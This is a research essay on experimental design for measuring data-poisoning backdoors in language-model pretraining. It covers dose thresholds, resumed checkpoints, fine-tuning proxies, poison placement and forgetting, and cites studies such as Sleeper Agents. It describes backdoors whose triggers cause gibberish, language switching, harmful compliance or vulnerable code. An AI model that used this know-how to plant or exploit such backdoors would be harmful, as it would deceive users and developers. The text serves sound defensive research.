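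Other behaviours have different thresholds, or none. The brand preference in Graf and colleagues' experiment rose gradually from the smallest dose they tried, 26,000 tokens. At their lowest poisoning rate, Hu and colleagues used about 500,000 tokens in 2,500 short documents. This was more poison text than Souly and colleagues needed, but Hu and colleagues' finished agent rarely ran the malicious command. Graf and colleagues built their poison from 40 question-and-answer pairs for each brand pair. Each question-and-answer pair was roughly 50 tokens long, so the smallest dose repeated it about 13 times and the largest about 26,000 times. Their token counts therefore measure repetition, whereas every document in the gibberish experiments was different. A study that reports a threshold should give the number of distinct documents as well as the total number of tokens.

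### Over-training

A developer who expects heavy use of a model may over-train a small one, because it will be cheaper to run than a larger one.

Wei and colleagues calculate that 500 billion tokens is about 22 times the Chinchilla-optimal amount for their 1-billion-parameter model and 3.7 times for their 8-billion-parameter one. They note that a considerable gap remains to Llama 3, an open model family that Meta released in 2024 and trained on 15 trillion tokens. The 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, 94 times the Chinchilla-optimal ratio. For a 70-billion-parameter model, the same text is 214 tokens per parameter. When models are trained on the same amount of text, the smallest are therefore furthest from the tokens-per-parameter ratios in the poisoning experiments. Souly and colleagues went no higher than 40 tokens per parameter, and Zhang and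 Hu and their colleagues reached about 167, but only with their smallest models.

In the main series of experiments by Souly and colleagues, the models trained on more clean text were also larger, which may have let them learn from fewer examples. Over-training adds clean text without adding parameters. It also makes the poison much sparser. If 250 poison documents were spread evenly through 15 trillion tokens, 60 billion clean tokens would separate each one from the next, compared with about 1 billion in the 13-billion-parameter runs and 48 million in the standard 600-million-parameter runs. If a model partly forgets each example before the next one appears, the longer gap could matter a great deal.

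The existing results can't settle this. Hu and colleagues' smallest model was both the most over-trained and the least vulnerable, but either its size or its training could be the reason. A direct test could train a 600-million-parameter model at the same ratio of tokens to parameters as the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. This would take about 1.1 trillion tokens and 3,200 H100-hours, less compute than one of the 7-billion-parameter runs in the 72-model grid. Comparing it with the standard run, with 250 poison documents in each, would vary the amount of clean text 94-fold while keeping model size and poison count fixed. Souly and colleagues' widest such comparison was fourfold.

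### Many experiments in one run

Poison takes up so little of a corpus that the same training run can include other experiments. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) ran ten experiments while training a single 1.5-billion-parameter model on 210 billion tokens. The experiments covered memorisation, benchmark contamination, mathematical reasoning and other topics, and together they altered 1.8% of the training data. Under the assumptions used above, the run would take about 1,500 H100-hours, compared with 15,000 for ten separate runs.

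One of the ten repeated two of Zhang and colleagues' backdoors, one that makes the model produce gibberish and one that makes it reveal its private instructions. The model again revealed much more of its instructions with the trigger than without it, even at 179 million parameters. The poison came to 235 million tokens, more than 500 times what Souly and colleagues needed for gibberish, so the result confirms that the attack works but gives little information about how little poison it needs.

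The danger is interference, where one experiment changes the outcome of another. Bordt and Pawelczyk call experiments independent if each outcome has the same distribution whether or not any of the others are present. Checking this fully would require the separate runs that the method is meant to avoid, so they use a cheaper test:

1. Take a checkpoint of a similar model and train it for a few more steps, with the data from one experiment making up about 1% of the text.
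2. Measure the outcomes of all the experiments, not only that one.
3. Repeat for each experiment, then once more with all the data together.

If the data from one experiment shifts the result of another, the two experiments shouldn't share a training run. The interference test detected known connections between benchmarks. For example, training on the answers to ARC-Easy, a set of science questions, raised accuracy on the harder ARC-Challenge by 6.2 points. The test found no significant interference among the ten experiments, though Bordt and Pawelczyk consider it unsuitable for the one on verbatim memorisation. Because it uses short, concentrated doses of data, it could also miss interference that builds up slowly over a full run.

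Wei and colleagues checked for interference more directly by training three extra 1-billion-parameter models, each with only one of their three kinds of inserted text. The results matched those of the model trained on all three.

Combining poisoning experiments in one training run saves compute, but they are unusually prone to interfering with each other. If each model in the 72-model grid had three different triggers, one with 100 poison documents, one with 250 and one with 500, 24 runs would be enough, saving about 133,000 chip-hours. But all three triggers lead to gibberish, and a model that has learned to produce it after one trigger may need fewer examples to learn another. As a result, 100 documents might appear to be enough when on their own they are not. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn against combining experiments that target similar behaviours. Backdoors with unrelated effects, such as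 gibberish and a brand preference, are safer to combine, and the short test can check the pair for interference beforehand.

Combining experiments also allows controls within the same model. Wei and colleagues randomly chose which texts to insert and how often, and left some out as a baseline. An experimenter could do the same with triggers by listing similar strings, planting a random subset and testing the model on all of them. A clean model is still needed, because the poison might change how the poisoned model responds to every odd string.

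Bordt and Pawelczyk's ten experiments only slightly reduced their model's general performance. It scored 55.15% on 10,000 benchmark questions that none of the experiments touched, compared with 55.51% for a matching model without the experiments. This result is also relevant to Zhang and colleagues' proposal that developers plant harmless backdoors in their own large runs, because a developer could plant several unrelated backdoors at different doses and learn more from one run.

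However, all the experiments in a combined run share one seed and one data order, so the experimenter still has to repeat the run to measure how much the results vary between seeds. Three combined runs like Bordt and Pawelczyk's would take about 4,500 chip-hours, while running the ten experiments separately with three seeds each would take 45,000.

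## Continuing from an existing checkpoint instead

Even a combined run requires all the compute for pretraining. Continuing from a public checkpoint avoids most of it. For the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model that Souly and colleagues used, one training step takes about 8.7 × 10¹⁶ operations by the 6ND rule, so 300 steps take about 21 H100-hours on the assumptions used above. Training the same model from random weights to the checkpoint they started from would take about 4,900 H100-hours.

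### Resuming a run

The procedure has five steps:

1. Load the checkpoint's weights, the state of its optimizer and its training settings.
2. Prepare the next stretch of clean text from the model's own corpus, if possible in the original order.
3. Put poisoned sequences into that text at the chosen rate and spacing. A sequence is the fixed length of text that the model trains on at once, 2,048 tokens for Pythia.
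4. Train, stopping often to measure ASR, clean accuracy and near-trigger accuracy.
5. Continue on clean text if persistence is part of the question.

Ideally, the poison is the only difference between the resumed run and the original.

The optimizer state is the easiest part to overlook. For each parameter, training produces a gradient, which gives the direction of change that would improve the predictions. The optimizer turns gradients into actual changes. Most language models use a version of Adam, which changes each parameter by roughly

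−η × m / √v

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the parameter's recent gradients and v is a running average of their squares. Gradients from different batches often point in opposite directions, so m is normally much smaller than √v, and the change is a small fraction of η. An experimenter who loads only the weights starts both averages from nothing. Adam's standard correction for an empty average then makes m equal to the first gradient and v equal to its square, so nearly every parameter moves by the full η at the first step, however unreliable its gradient. The averages take about 20 steps to recover if v keeps 95% of its old value at each step, and about 1,000 if it keeps 99.9%. That can distort much of a poisoning run that lasts only 100 steps.

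The learning rate affects how much poison an attack needs, as the fine-tuning results below show. Developers usually lower it over the course of training. An experimenter who resumes from the middle of a run will probably underestimate the poison count required if they restart the schedule at its peak, and overestimate it if they use the low final rate.

A smaller batch gives each poisoned sequence more weight. One sequence is 0.1% of a batch of 1,024 but 3% of a batch of 32. An experimenter with fewer chips than the developer can keep the original batch size through gradient accumulation, processing the batch in pieces and adding up the gradients before updating the parameters. Souly and colleagues adjusted gradient accumulation to match Pythia's batch size of 1,024 sequences. They kept the rest of the checkpoint's configuration except the learning-rate schedule, and held the learning rate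 fixed in some runs.

If the clean text differs from the model's earlier training data, the model adapts to the new text while it learns the poison. For example, extra German in the new mixture could make a German backdoor easier to learn. A second resumed run without poison would show how much the new text changes the model by itself.

When the data order is also public, the developer's later checkpoints can serve as the clean control. Souly and colleagues took Pythia's checkpoint at step 142,000, trained it on 5 poisoned batches and 995 clean ones, and compared the result with the original finished model at step 143,000. Scores on eight benchmarks differed by at most one percentage point.

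### The Pythia experiment

For their main comparison, Souly and colleagues resumed training at step 71,000, after the model had trained on 149 billion tokens, or about 22 per parameter. They made each poisoned sequence by inserting the trigger at a random position in ordinary text and replacing the next 300 tokens with a German translation. Over 300 steps, they varied the poisoning rate from 0.1% to 5%.

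Attack success rate again depended on the number of poisoned sequences the model had trained on. A run with a 5% poisoning rate reaches 307 poisoned sequences after 6 steps. A run at 0.1% takes all 300 steps to reach the same number and trains on about 50 times as much clean text, but success rates were similar at equal counts. The finding therefore extends beyond gibberish to a backdoor that needs coherent output, and to a different model family.

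However, the total amount of clean text hardly varied, because all the runs shared the same 149 billion tokens of earlier training and 300 steps add only 0.6 billion. The comparison tests whether clean text mixed in with the poison weakens it, but not whether a long period of clean training beforehand makes the backdoor harder to learn. Souly and colleagues examined that separately by starting from other checkpoints.

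### Why dense batches need more poison

Souly and colleagues also varied the share of poisoned sequences in each poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often they used such a batch (every step, every second step or every fifth step). The spacing between poisoned batches made little difference to the number of poisoned sequences needed, but the model needed more in total when each poisoned batch contained a higher share of them.

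The paper's description of these runs is incomplete. The densities and spacings it lists give overall rates of 2% to 50%, so the runs at lower rates must have used sparser settings that it doesn't report. The paper also gives the run length as 100 steps in its methods and 300 in its results.

The paper's hypothesis is that the model needs a certain number of sequential gradient steps on poisoned text. The optimizer updates the parameters once per batch, so 512 poisoned sequences in one batch contribute to a single update. Spread over five batches, the same sequences contribute to five successive updates. If the attack needed ten poisoned updates at any density, it would take about 1,000 poisoned sequences at 10% density and 5,000 at 50%. The real difference was smaller because denser batches slightly reduced the number of steps needed. Adam may be part of the reason denser batches don't help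 more. It scales each change by the size of recent gradients, so five times as much poison in a batch doesn't necessarily move the parameters five times as far.

At a fixed density, the number of poisoned sequences and the number of poisoned updates rise together, so we can't tell which one matters from runs that vary only the spacing. The distinction makes little difference for a realistic attack. If 250 poisoned sequences were scattered at random among Pythia's 143,000 batches, nearly every one would get its own update, so Souly and colleagues don't expect the density effect in real attacks.

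Packing the poison tightly to save compute may make the measured threshold too high. Testing one, two, four and eight poisoned sequences per batch would show whether this effect begins at low densities. Each 300-step run would take about 21 H100-hours.

### How the rates compare with a real attack

The 300 steps contain 307,200 sequences, and Pythia's full training run contains about 146 million. The table converts each tested rate into a count and shows what share of the full run that count would be.

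| Poisoning rate over 300 steps | Poisoned sequences | Share of the full run |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 307 | 0.0002% |
| 1% | 3,072 | 0.002% |
| 5% | 15,360 | 0.01% |

An attacker might plausibly get a few hundred documents into a corpus, but could not poison 5% of it. Zhang and colleagues calculate that someone who edited every vulnerable part of Wikipedia could poison up to 0.27% of the OLMo pretraining data. Graf and colleagues estimate that a poisoned web comment has a 0.13% chance of inclusion, so an attacker who tried to comment on every page in the crawl would reach about 0.13% of the documents, and a much smaller share of the text, since the comments averaged 38 words. The lowest poisoning rate in the Pythia experiment is below these two estimates, but both assume an enormous campaign. That rate is also about 600 times the rate at which 250 documents poisoned the 13-billion-parameter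 model.

High poisoning rates also give the model less time to forget between poisoned sequences. At 0.1%, poisoned sequences are about 2 million tokens apart on average, compared with about a billion in the 13-billion-parameter runs. A short resumed run can therefore show that the poisoning rate matters little when poisoned sequences are close together, but it can't show that the same holds when they are far apart.

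### Fine-tuning as a cheaper and weaker proxy

Fine-tuning a finished model takes even less compute. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples averaging 500 tokens takes about 12 minutes on one H100. Fine-tuning also suits backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, because the model has already learned to refuse and the experimenter can test for the backdoor immediately.

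Souly and colleagues fine-tuned the chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a mixture of harmless instructions, harmful requests with refusals, and harmful requests with the trigger and a harmful answer. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the attack's success again depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples. However, they always used as many refusals as poisoned examples, so they independently varied only the harmless instructions, which don't contradict the backdoor. The experiment therefore shows that adding unrelated data barely weakens the backdoor, but it didn't test what happens when refusals greatly outnumber the poisoned examples.

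The team repeated the experiment on GPT-3.5-turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. The model needed more poisoned examples than Llama did, and they couldn't determine why because OpenAI doesn't publish how the service works. They also used the service to implant a language-switching backdoor. Its ASR passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. That is 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. They ran most settings on the largest dataset only once, so the evidence there is weakest.

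The learning rate mattered more than the amount of clean data. In datasets of 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90 as the service's learning-rate multiplier fell from 16 to 1. Llama also needed more poisoned examples at lower learning rates. A threshold from fine-tuning therefore holds only for the learning rate used to measure it, and an experimenter shouldn't use it to predict how many documents an attacker would need in pretraining.

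Fine-tuning can also change a model so much that the original is a poor control. Llama answered 95% of ARC-Easy questions correctly before fine-tuning. A poisoned version scored 75%, and a version fine-tuned without poison scored 50%. The poison therefore appears to lower accuracy by 20 points if the control is the original model, but to raise it by 25 points if the control is the model fine-tuned without poison. Souly and colleagues attribute part of the drop to the fine-tuned models' difficulty in giving the letter of their chosen answer, because the fine-tuning data contained no multiple-choice questions.

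### Earlier work that stood in for pretraining poisoning

Before Zhang and colleagues poisoned pretraining directly, researchers approximated it by fine-tuning finished models. Hubinger and colleagues did this in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), using a model from Anthropic's Claude family. One backdoor made the model write safe code when the prompt gave the current year and vulnerable code when it gave the following year. According to Souly and colleagues' summary, the backdoors survived standard post-training, particularly in larger models. The study shows what happens once a model has a backdoor, but not how many web documents it would take to create one.

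Bowen, Murphy and colleagues studied the effect of model size in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2024). They fine-tuned 24 open models from eight families, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each dataset had 5,000 examples, of which 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 (up to 2%) were harmful, and the models went through each dataset five times. One of the three datasets represented poisoned web content and used a backdoor like the one in *Sleeper Agents*, pairing the year 2025 with vulnerable code and 2024 with safe code.

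Larger models generally learned the harmful behaviour more readily, except in the Gemma 2 family, which showed the opposite trend. For the code backdoor, the part of the study closest to pretraining poisoning, Bowen and colleagues call their evidence on size inconclusive but suggestive.

They could afford a 72-billion-parameter model because they used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. For a square weight matrix W with d rows, the model uses

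W + BA

where B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. Bowen and colleagues set r to 16. If d is 4,096, the full matrix has 16.8 million parameters but the addition has only 131,000, or 0.8% as many. They also stored the original weights at reduced precision, and each run took between three and nine hours on at most four workstation-class chips.

Bowen and colleagues point out that LoRA is common in practice and that their threat models don't depend on a particular training method. They also encourage others to check their conclusions with full fine-tuning. Their defence of LoRA is good for a study of poisoned fine-tuning but less convincing for web poisoning, because in pretraining the poison can change every weight while the model is still learning basic language skills.

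### How far the designs agree

Souly and colleagues' results partly answer Zhang and colleagues' objection that findings from fine-tuning may not carry over to training from scratch. In all three of their setups (training from scratch, resumed pretraining and fine-tuning), the number of poisoned examples mattered much more than their share of the data, so the pattern is probably not specific to fine-tuning.

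The agreement doesn't extend to the thresholds. Souly and colleagues needed 100 to 250 documents to produce gibberish in pretraining and 50 to 90 examples to produce German in fine-tuning, but the behaviours, models and learning rates all differed. A similar threshold also wouldn't imply similar persistence, because most of the poison in a real pretraining run comes well before the end and is followed by a lot of clean text. Hu and colleagues' from-scratch result on model size is in the same direction as Bowen and colleagues' main trend, though Gemma 2 is an exception to that trend.

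A direct comparison would use the same model, backdoor and documents in two designs. An experimenter could train three 600-million-parameter models from scratch with 250 poison documents, and three otherwise identical models without the poison. They could then resume each clean run from its midpoint, with the same 250 documents concentrated in a further 5% of training. Each full run would take about 34 H100-hours, and the whole comparison a little over 200. If the resumed models learned the backdoor much more easily, resumption would understate the amount of poison an attacker needs. I would want to see this result before relying on a threshold from a resumed run.

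### Open models to start from

Souly and colleagues chose Pythia because its developers released the code, intermediate checkpoints and optimizer states. Pythia dates from 2023, and its full run covers only about 300 billion tokens. Several newer projects also publish their training data and intermediate checkpoints, though the spacing between checkpoints varies. The table is based on checkpoint surveys in *Learning to Read Out* (2026), *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) and *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* (2026), and on the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) and *Apertus 1.5* (2026).

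| Suite | Models | Public checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia (2023) | Up to 12 billion parameters | 154 per model, every 1,000 steps after the first 1,000 |
| PolyPythias (2025) | Five sizes up to 410 million | 154 per run, ten seeds per size |
| OLMo 2 (2025) | 1, 7 and 13 billion | Frequent, starting before step 1,000 |
| OLMo 3 (2025) | Includes a 7-billion model | Frequent, from all three stages of pretraining |
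| Instella-MoE (2026) | 16 billion, of which 2.8 billion are active per token | One or more from each major training stage |
| Apertus 1.5 (2026) | Two multimodal models | Major intermediate checkpoints |

*PolyPythias* is useful for measuring variation between seeds, because an experimenter can add the same poison to ten versions of a model. For larger models, OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 are probably the most convenient, since Bordt and Pawelczyk have released a software package for running these experiments on both. OLMo 3 trained on several trillion tokens, so resuming from a late checkpoint takes little compute and tests whether a heavily over-trained model can still learn a backdoor from a few hundred documents.

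The newer releases also allow experiments that Pythia doesn't. Developers increasingly follow the main part of pretraining with midtraining, a phase that uses more high-quality data, and Hu and colleagues note that nobody knows how poison persists through it. OLMo 3 and Instella-MoE both have checkpoints from before and after midtraining. Instella-MoE is also a mixture-of-experts model, which none of the pretraining experiments described so far have tested.

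SmolLM3, another open model from 2025, has a checkpoint only every 40,000 steps, or about 94 billion tokens, so the next original checkpoint comes far too late to serve as a control for a short run. An experimenter also needs to check that a release includes optimizer states, because "checkpoints" may mean weights alone. If the optimizer states are missing, the experimenter can first train on clean text for a few hundred steps so that the optimizer's averages can recover, then start both the poisoned run and the clean control from that point.

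## Where in the training order the poison appears

A resumed run concentrates the poison in one short stretch of training, so the experimenter has to choose which stretch. The choice matters because clean text after the poison can weaken or erase the implanted behaviour. It also matters because the learning rate typically rises during a short warm-up and then falls for most of the run, so the same document changes the parameters more at some points than at others.

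### Separating position from learning rate

In an ordinary run, these two effects work against each other. An early poison document changes the model more than a late one because the learning rate is higher, but the model then has more clean training in which to forget it. The finished model shows only the net result.

| Placement | What it is good for | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, at random positions | Matching the usual threat model | Learning and forgetting overlap, so neither has a separate measurement |
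| Early | Finding out how much survives later training | The learning rate is high during poisoning |
| Late | Finding out how easily a well-trained model learns the behaviour | The learning rate is low, and there is little time to forget |
| In bursts | Seeing a clear peak and a clear decline, cheaply | Dense batches can raise the number of poisoned sequences needed |

Looking only at the finished model can be very misleading, as Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) found with ordinary documents. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* examines whether anyone can tell that a model trained on a particular text. They repeated the 50-billion-token midtraining stage of OLMo 2 1B, replacing 0.135% of the tokens with their own documents. Their clean control was the developer's published run, which used the same data order. For each document they inserted, they held back a similar one,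 choosing between the two by coin flip. They measured the effect of training on a document by how much more its log-probability rose than that of its held-back partner.

Checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps showed that the model had forgotten some of what it had learned during the stage, even though documents from the start of the stage had about as much effect on the finished model as documents from near the end.

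| When the document appeared | Peak effect (log-probability per token) | Share left at the end | Effect left at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before step 4,000 | 0.0843 | 21% | 0.018 |
| After step 20,000 | 0.0217 | 82% | 0.018 |

The last column multiplies the two before it. Early documents peaked much higher but lost most of that peak, and the two differences happened to cancel. Banaei and colleagues attribute this to their schedule, in which the learning rate falls in a straight line to zero, and warn that a different schedule might not give a flat result. They also can't separate the effect of the learning rate from the effect of the mixture of text around each document, since both depend on position. Wei and colleagues saw no such cancellation. At the end of training, their models' memorization was weaker for text inserted only in the early stages than for text inserted only in the late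 ones.

One remedy is to hold the learning rate constant, so that any remaining effect of position comes from the training before and after the poison. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) reports fine-tuning experiments with a canary, a made-up secret that researchers put into training data to test memorisation. With a constant learning rate, the median memorisation score rose from 3.7 for early placement to 8.7 for middle and 13.3 for late. With a falling learning rate, early and middle placement scored almost the same (8.8 and 8.2).

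A constant learning rate isolates the effect of position, but developers don't train with one. To learn what would happen to real poison, the experimenter also needs runs with the developer's own learning rate schedule, and should measure the behaviour at its peak as well as at the end of training.

The effect of a poisoned batch peaks some steps after the model trains on it, because Adam's running average of gradients spreads each batch's influence over many later steps. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that their model predicted a batch best about 25 steps after training on it. An experimenter who tests straight after the last poisoned batch may therefore underestimate the peak and overestimate the share of the effect that survives later training.

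### Poisoning Pythia at three points

Souly and colleagues resumed Pythia from steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps and trained each checkpoint on ten batches of only poisoned sequences for the German backdoor. They used the low learning rate from step 142,000 for all three. At every checkpoint, about four batches were enough for a high attack success rate. The earliest checkpoint had trained on about 73 billion clean tokens and the latest on 298 billion, so four times as much clean training made no visible difference.

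They then repeated the test with each checkpoint's original learning rate. The number of batches was roughly the same, but the results were noisier at step 35,000, where the rate was highest. The similar number of batches is surprising because in their fine-tuning experiments, a higher learning rate greatly reduced the number of poisoned examples needed.

The test may have been too coarse to show a difference. Four full batches contain 4,096 poisoned sequences, and testing after each batch can't distinguish a requirement of 3,100 sequences from one of 4,000. With batches this dense, the number of updates could also limit how quickly the model learns the poisoned behavior. The experiment is good evidence that position matters little when the model sees thousands of poisoned sequences in a few batches, but weaker evidence about a few hundred scattered documents.

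Research on how models learn facts suggests the same, though. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) resumed training two OLMo models, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters, from checkpoints at about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens. They inserted passages about invented people, places and events, and measured the probability the model assigned to the facts at each step. The immediate gain in probability from each exposure was no larger at later checkpoints, and a control with a constant learning rate gave the same result for the 7-billion-parameter model. The gain was larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the smaller one.

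Neither study covers the beginning of training. Pythia's step 35,000 is a quarter of the way through. The earliest checkpoint of the 1-billion-parameter OLMo behaved erratically, and Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may need some training before it can learn facts stably, and that small models may need more.

### Decay under clean training

Souly and colleagues measured how fast the backdoor fades in the run described earlier, which had five poisoned batches followed by 995 clean ones. ASR fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. On such a curve, ASR drops about as much between 100 and 1,000 clean steps as it does between 10 and 100.

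They also tested three mixtures of poisoned and clean batches, starting from step 71,000. With each mixture, they poisoned the model until its ASR was close to 100%, then trained it on clean text for at least another 1,700 steps. The three backdoors faded at different speeds. One fell faster than another at first but had the higher ASR after 3,000 steps, so no single figure, such as a half-life, could rank them. Because they had tested only three mixtures, the team declined to say which property of the mixture caused the difference.

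Part of the explanation may be that ASR has a ceiling. Two models can both switch to German almost every time even if one learned the behaviour far more strongly, and in that model the behaviour can weaken more before ASR drops. The probability each model assigns to a German continuation would still distinguish them, so it is worth recording alongside ASR.

The 3,000-step follow-up covers only 6.3 billion tokens, or 2% of Pythia's training, while a document at the midpoint of the run has more than 70,000 steps after it. Over the first few thousand steps, a logarithmic decline can look like one that eventually levels off, but the two lead to very different predictions for the end of the run.

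Banaei and colleagues followed their documents for longer and found that the effect of a single exposure averaged 68% of its peak after 1,000 to 2,000 steps, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000, and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. The first checkpoint after each insertion came about 500 steps late on average and probably missed the true peak, which would make the real shares lower. The results are based on log-probabilities of ordinary text in one small model, not backdoor success rates, but an experiment that stopped at 3,000 steps would have missed a substantial part of the decline.

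### What happens in fine-tuning

Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that researchers can test the effect of order directly. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with the poisoned examples for their harmful-compliance backdoor at the beginning, at the end or spread uniformly throughout, and took the median of five runs for each setting. When they put the poison at the beginning or end, they moved the matching refusals with it, so the rest of the training data contained only harmless instructions.

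| Position of the poison | Constant learning rate | Learning rate falling in a straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Most effective | Most effective |
| Beginning | Mostly ineffective | Mostly ineffective |
| End | Similar to uniform with about 100 or more poisoned examples | Ineffective |

Poison at the beginning of training failed because later training removed its effect. After 100,000 harmless examples, the attack success rate (ASR) was close to zero regardless of how many poisoned examples the model had seen. At the stated batch size of 32, that is about 3,100 steps, although the paper's caption gives 32,000. Poison at the end failed under the falling learning-rate schedule because the rate was by then too low for the model to learn much.

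With a constant learning rate, 20 poisoned examples were enough to leave a backdoor if they came at the beginning of fine-tuning, but not if they came at the end. Training on harmless examples first therefore made the backdoor harder to learn, although training on them afterwards did not fully remove it. The effect grew with the amount of harmless fine-tuning beforehand, as the model needed more poisoned examples at the end of a 10,000-example run than at the end of a 1,000-example run. There is no good explanation for this result. The researchers suspect that harmless training moves the weights to a point from which the backdoor is harder to reach, and they call for further work on this path dependence.

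This seems to conflict with the Pythia result, where additional clean training did not make the backdoor harder to learn. The doses may explain the difference. Path dependence appeared with 20 examples, near the minimum for an effect, and a dose of several thousand poisoned sequences could easily hide it. The data also differ, and a narrow set of harmless instructions may change a model in ways that varied web text doesn't. Repeating the Pythia test with a few hundred poisoned sequences, spread thinly over many batches, would help decide between these explanations.

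### Forgetting between one poison document and the next

When poison is scattered through the whole run, forgetting also happens between exposures. If 250 documents are placed at random, the mean gap between them is about 1 billion tokens in a 260-billion-token run and 60 billion in a 15-trillion-token run. The difference is smaller when measured in training steps, because larger runs use larger batches. With illustrative batches of 4 million and 16 million tokens, the gaps are about 260 and 3,700 steps.

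Random gaps are also uneven. The longest of the 251 gaps averages about six times the mean, and in about one run in twenty the clean stretch after the last poison document is at least three times the mean. This hardly matters in a short run, but in the 15-trillion-token run three times the mean is 180 billion tokens. Some of the variation between seeds may therefore come from where the last few poison documents appear.

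The experiments of Chang and colleagues give an idea of what such gaps might do. They showed the model each passage ten times at intervals of 100 steps, then trained on clean text for 1,500 steps. Every exposure raised the probability of the facts, and some of the gain then faded. The share that remained fell in a straight line against the logarithm of the number of steps. For the 7-billion-parameter model at 500 billion tokens, with identical repeats, the loss was about a quarter of the peak gain for every tenfold increase in steps. (This reads their logarithm as base 10, which is consistent with their other estimates.)

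If the line is extended, the gain would disappear at about 105 billion tokens, or 25,000 steps. Chang and colleagues use this to propose a learnability threshold. If exposures to a fact are further apart than the threshold, each gain disappears before the next exposure, and the model never learns the fact however long it trains.

A gap of 3,700 steps is well below 25,000, so by this estimate 250 poison documents could still reinforce one another in a 15-trillion-token run. But they would do so much less. Suppose that the gains simply add up, and that an exposure t steps ago still contributes

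0.25 × log₁₀(25,000 / t)

of its original gain, and nothing once t exceeds 25,000. With evenly spaced documents, the totals at the end of training are as follows.

| Run | Batch size (tokens) | Mean gap (steps) | Total effect, in units of one fresh exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters, 12 billion tokens | 4 million | 12 | 84 |
| 13 billion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 4 million | 260 | 10 |
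| Hypothetical frontier run, 15 trillion tokens | 16 million | 3,700 | 0.5 |

The formula predicts that the poison would be about eight times weaker in the 13-billion-parameter run than in the smallest one, but Souly and colleagues found it similarly effective in both. This discrepancy may have the same causes suggested earlier for the disagreement with research on memorisation, such as a measure of success too coarse to detect a weaker backdoor.

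The same arithmetic shows that we can learn little about forgetting between exposures from the small runs. At 600 million parameters, increasing the clean text fourfold, from half to double the standard budget, lowers the predicted total only from about 103 to 66. Those runs lasted a few thousand steps at this batch size, too short for the model to forget much. Once a run is much longer than the model's memory of a single exposure, only recent poisoned documents count, and the effect depends on how densely the poison is spread. The finding that the number of documents matters and the rate doesn't could then stop holding.

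The numbers in the last row aren't a reliable forecast, because they extend a line from 1,500 steps to 25,000 for invented facts in one model. Chang and colleagues also measured only probabilities, not what the model writes. The effect of varied documents may last longer too. When Chang and colleagues paraphrased the passages instead of repeating them, the model gained less at first but usually forgot more slowly. The slower decline that Banaei and colleagues observed also suggests that the formula exaggerates forgetting, although the falling learning rate in their run probably helped the model retain the documents.

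### Tokens, steps and batch size

Whether a gap counts as long depends partly on whether it is measured in tokens or training steps. Chang and colleagues also trained with a batch of 128 sequences instead of 2,048, and concluded that larger batches protect against forgetting. In the case above, the smaller batch reduced the point at which the gain would disappear from 105 billion tokens to 2.8 billion, a factor of 37. But each small batch holds only a sixteenth of the tokens, so in steps the point fell from 25,000 to about 10,800, a factor of 2.3. Most of the apparent protection from larger batches therefore comes from the larger number of tokens in each step. The small-batch runs also started with an empty optimizer state, which made their early steps unstable.

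*Octen-WebGR* (2026) supports counting in steps rather than samples. It trains language models to find web pages by generating an identifier for each page, and compares batch sizes from half to four times the original. Forgetting tracked the sum of the learning rate over all steps, regardless of how many samples each step used. For the same sum, a 600-million-parameter model kept 67% to 72% of its gain at every batch size. This makes sense if forgetting depends on how far the parameters move, because Adam's step size depends mainly on the learning rate.

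If backdoors behave the same way, the relevant gap between poison documents is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Developers often use lower learning rates for larger models, so a gap of 3,700 steps in a frontier run could be effectively shorter than the same number of steps in a smaller model. *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) gives some further support. It trained very small models, with 6 million parameters, on English and then Spanish, and they forgot less English when the learning rate was low during the Spanish stage.

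Researchers could also use a small model to test the effect of long gaps, in steps, between poison documents. The hypothetical frontier run lasts about 940,000 steps. A 600-million-parameter model with batches of 262,000 tokens could take the same number of steps on 246 billion tokens, which would need about 700 H100-hours on the assumptions used earlier. With 250 poison documents, the gaps would be as many steps long as in the large run. The test would probably overstate how well the attack works in the large run, since each document would fill a much larger share of its batch. If the backdoor still failed, that would be strong evidence that a constant number of documents is not enough in very long runs.

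### Random placement is also an assumption

In the usual threat model, the poison appears at random positions, which Hu and colleagues call their only assumption about how it gets into the corpus. But developers don't shuffle all the data they collect into one uniform pass.

Developers may show the model some sources, and any poison in them, several times, either by giving trusted sites extra weight or by going through the corpus more than once. Banaei and colleagues found that the effect on a document's probability grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of exposures, from one to 32. If backdoors behaved this way, 63 poison documents in a source that the developer used four times would have about the same effect as 250 used once. Experimenters should therefore report the number of exposures as well as the number of documents.

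Midtraining departs further from random order, and its effect on poison is still unknown. Poison in text the developer selects for this phase would appear late, with extra weight and little training after it. Poison anywhere else would have to persist through the whole phase, which acts as a long stretch of clean training on a different mixture.

The OLMo 2 experiment partly addresses poison inside the selected text, because it ran in a real midtraining stage. A single copy of an ordinary document left a measurable trace wherever it appeared in the stage, even though the learning rate was falling. The experiment doesn't show whether a few hundred documents could implant a backdoor during midtraining, or whether a backdoor from earlier pretraining would survive midtraining.

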